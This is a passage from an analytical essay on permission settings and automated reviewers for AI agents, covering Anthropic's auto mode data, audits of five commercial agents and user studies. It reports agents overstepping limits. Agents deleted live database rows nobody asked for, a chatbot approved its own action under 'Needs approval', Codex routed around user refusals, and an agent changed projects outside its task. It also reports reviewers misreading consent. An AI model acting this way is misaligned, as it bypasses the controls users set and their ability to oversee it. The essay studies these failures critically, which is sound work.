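Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by studying sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

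This suggests that manual approval let through more harm, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the people and projects may have differed between modes.

The earlier post reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few harmful actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. We also can't use these 52 actions to tell whether auto mode is better than people, because some were collected when an employee refused them.

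In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could take a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The Lisbon policy's recipient rule has a similar flaw, because it treats a request to email Ana as consent to email her colleagues.

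In an update dated October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode, already the default for many Claude Code users, would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The approval figures therefore describe a setup that many of these users are moving away from, although Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whole plans and single steps

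Users rejected plans 13 times as often as single actions, which seems to suggest that people review a whole proposal more closely than its steps. If so, that is encouraging for compiled policies, which users also see as a whole before the work starts.

The gap does show that people often engage with plans, because someone who approved by reflex would reject none. But a user may reject a plan because they want to add a requirement, change the order of the work or choose another method. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, so its data don't distinguish users who refined a sound plan from those who found an error.

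The comparison is also between one decision about a plan and many decisions about single steps. If users refused each prompt 3% of the time, independently, they would refuse at least one prompt in 39% of sessions with 16 prompts and in 78% of sessions with 50. People may therefore object to single steps in as many sessions as they object to plans. Rejecting a plan is also easier, because no work has started and the user is already waiting to read it.

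People probably also have stronger opinions about which flight the agent will book than about the wording of a recipient rule, so they may push back less on policies than on plans. Comparing each rejected plan with its replacement would give better evidence, because it would show how often the replacement dropped an action that went too far.

### What five commercial agents did with a user's settings

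Understanding a permission setting is of little use to a reviewer if the software doesn't follow it. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with new accounts. They granted each agent a few permissions where it offered any, gave it tasks under every available setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
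|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes approved its own action under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders, through prompts | They found no way inside the app to withdraw access from a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | They found no way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without a permission prompt |
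| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Prompts, or an automated reviewer that is off by default | The reviewer covers every tool in a session or none |

The researchers set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it for a draft. The chatbot created the draft without asking for approval, and the browser's log marked the action as needing none. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Users could stop this only by blocking the tool.

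An unsent draft does little harm, and it is reasonable to infer permission from a request for a draft. But the setting's label described different behavior, so even a user who read it carefully and understood it would have been wrong about what the software did.

Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, also behaved differently from what its screen suggested. Its request for permission to delete files implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task. New sessions started without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission if the user reopened it. The only ways the researchers found to end the access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to remove the app.

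These observations come from one team, the products change often, and their internal rules are secret. But the problem seems to extend beyond two companies. Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found permissions that applied more broadly than the user had chosen, as well as missing or deceptive ways to revoke access.

### Plain-language rules without compilation

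None of the five agents used a model to compile user-written rules, so none had a compiled policy to show. The sample covers only two companies, and other companies' products may work differently.

Claude Code's auto mode accepts rules in ordinary language. Anthropic supplies more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of which services to trust. Users can print the full list with one command and edit it. The automated reviewer reads this text whenever it judges an action.

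The screen can't misstate the rules, because the user reads exactly the text that the automated reviewer receives, and no model translates it into formal rules. But nobody can work out in advance what the rules allow, because that depends on how the reviewer interprets them each time. If the Lisbon user wrote "spend no more than $400 on the trip", the reviewer might or might not add up the ticket, the bag and the seat correctly. Software can test a compiled rule against that case before the agent starts and get the same answer every time.

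### What practitioners say they do

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents. They then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares overlap.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
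| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want prompts each time | 22.4% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

In these answers, people say they spend little effort on routine requests and more on risky or surprising ones, which is sensible. The usage records are consistent with this, since careful readers would also approve most prompts. The result from Anthropic's testers is harder to reconcile with it, because 86% of them approved a planted command that was both dangerous and out of place.

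Some of that difference may come from who took part. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may include many people with strong views about permissions. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who could answer at more length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

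About 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56% of administrator rights on their computer. By that standard, most of them should refuse the Lisbon inbox rule. Many would probably accept it, though, because they would be trying to send an itinerary, not answering a general question. The usage records suggest a similar gap between stated limits and approvals, since a rule that allows any Python program also lets that program read every file the user can read.

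Time pressure came up repeatedly in the interviews. One participant said that constant prompts defeat "the point of being faster". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he wouldn't read anything and would only test the result. A user who is about to miss a cheap fare may likewise approve a travel policy without reading it.

Two other interviews are relevant to how people should write rules. One participant refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. He had blocked an action when he may have wanted to block an outcome. Another participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. That permission was broader than the task required. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach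 as well as a single action.

### What people choose for an imagined assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train a fictional assistant and kept the responses of 203. Participants first picked the data they thought the assistant would need for a request, such as booking a trip. They then decided whether it could share each piece, choosing "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, and participants saw a warning to watch for this.

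| The data was | The participant thought it was | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | 89% |
| Needed | Not needed | 67% |
| Not needed | Needed | 78% |
| Not needed | Not needed | 38% |

People who recognised unnecessary data were much more likely to refuse to share it, but they still shared it 38% of the time. Making overbroad access obvious in a policy would therefore not stop everyone from approving it. Participants may have had little reason to refuse, since the data was imaginary and some of it, such as the name of a workspace, was harmless.

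People also withheld data that tasks required. They refused to share passport information 54% of the time, and they disagreed about it more than about almost any other kind of data. Perhaps half of users would be happy with a Lisbon policy that withholds the passport, because they would rather type the number in themselves. A model writing the policy would have to ask each user which they prefer.

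### How well a model predicted the choices

Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could predict these decisions. They gave a language model each person's earlier choices, some background about the person, and recommendations based on people with similar choices. The model was right 85.1% of the time.

That figure covers only the firm answers, "always" and "never", which made up about 45% of choices on average. In the other cases, people asked the assistant to check again next time, much as Yan's participants mostly chose "ask". Among the firm answers used for testing, 69% were "always", so a program that predicted "always" every time would have scored 69%. Without any history of a person's choices, the model did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Its advantage came almost entirely from seeing earlier decisions, and even a few helped.

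Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the 26% of requests where the model was most confident. Software that decided only those requests would get one or two wrong out of every 100 it received and leave 74 to the user. Predictions were best for harmless matters on which people agree, such as hobbies, while accuracy fell to 59% for payment details. Most of the errors with payment details were refusals to share things the person would have shared. Such refusals are safer than sharing too much, but they would leave the Lisbon agent unable to pay for the ticket.

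### What people want after a second look

A prediction can match a decision that the person would regret. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for such decisions, though with phone permissions. Its 307 participants described their privacy preferences in a short statement and then decided on requests from well-known apps. They refused only 55% of the requests that were clearly unnecessary, and 8% of those that the app clearly needed. An approval therefore roughly halved the odds that a request was unnecessary.

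GPT-4o made its own decisions about whether to allow access, based on each participant's statement. Participants then saw up to eight of these decisions with the model's reasons. The sample included 611 decisions on which the participant and the model had disagreed.

| The participant's first decision | Now agreed with the model | Still disagreed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 60% | 31% | 10% |
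| Allow once | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All 611 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

People changed about half of these first decisions on a second look, so a record of what somebody clicked is a poor guide to what they want. Most of the changes made the decisions stricter. People who had allowed something were more than twice as likely to accept a stricter answer as people who had refused were to accept a looser one.

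The later answers may not reflect people's true preferences, because participants reconsidered while reading an argument for the other side. Some of the 27% may have been right the first time. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, a news report on the study, reports that the model's explanations led some users to support unsafe decisions. A better test would show people their decisions again a day later, without advice.

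### When prediction could replace review

Anyone who trains a model on approvals has to decide which approvals reflect what users want. A program that predicted "approve" for every Claude Code prompt would be right 97% of the time but would block no actions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Groschupp and colleagues found that adding a written statement of preferences raised GPT-4o's agreement with users' decisions from 66% to 70% overall, but lowered it by as much as 33 percentage points for some people.

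Predicting a person's choice seems reasonable when they have made similar choices before, little can go wrong, and they can easily undo the result. It could be used to decide whether the Lisbon agent may look up the weather or read the user's seat preference. But users lose a chance to notice something wrong, and they may not learn that a decision was made at all, as happened with the email draft.

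A model trained on past approvals can't replace review for limits that apply to a single task. For example, a user's earlier trips don't show whether a $400 limit is meant to cover the bag and the seat. Only the user knows that, and a model that had seen many approvals of separate small payments would probably allow another one.

Software could also use predictions to choose which rules to mark for the user's attention during a review and which narrower versions to offer. Groschupp and colleagues' results suggest that people accept this kind of advice more readily when it narrows access. Such advice would address the most damaging errors in an approved policy, which are those that allow too much access. No published study seems to have tested a review screen that works this way.
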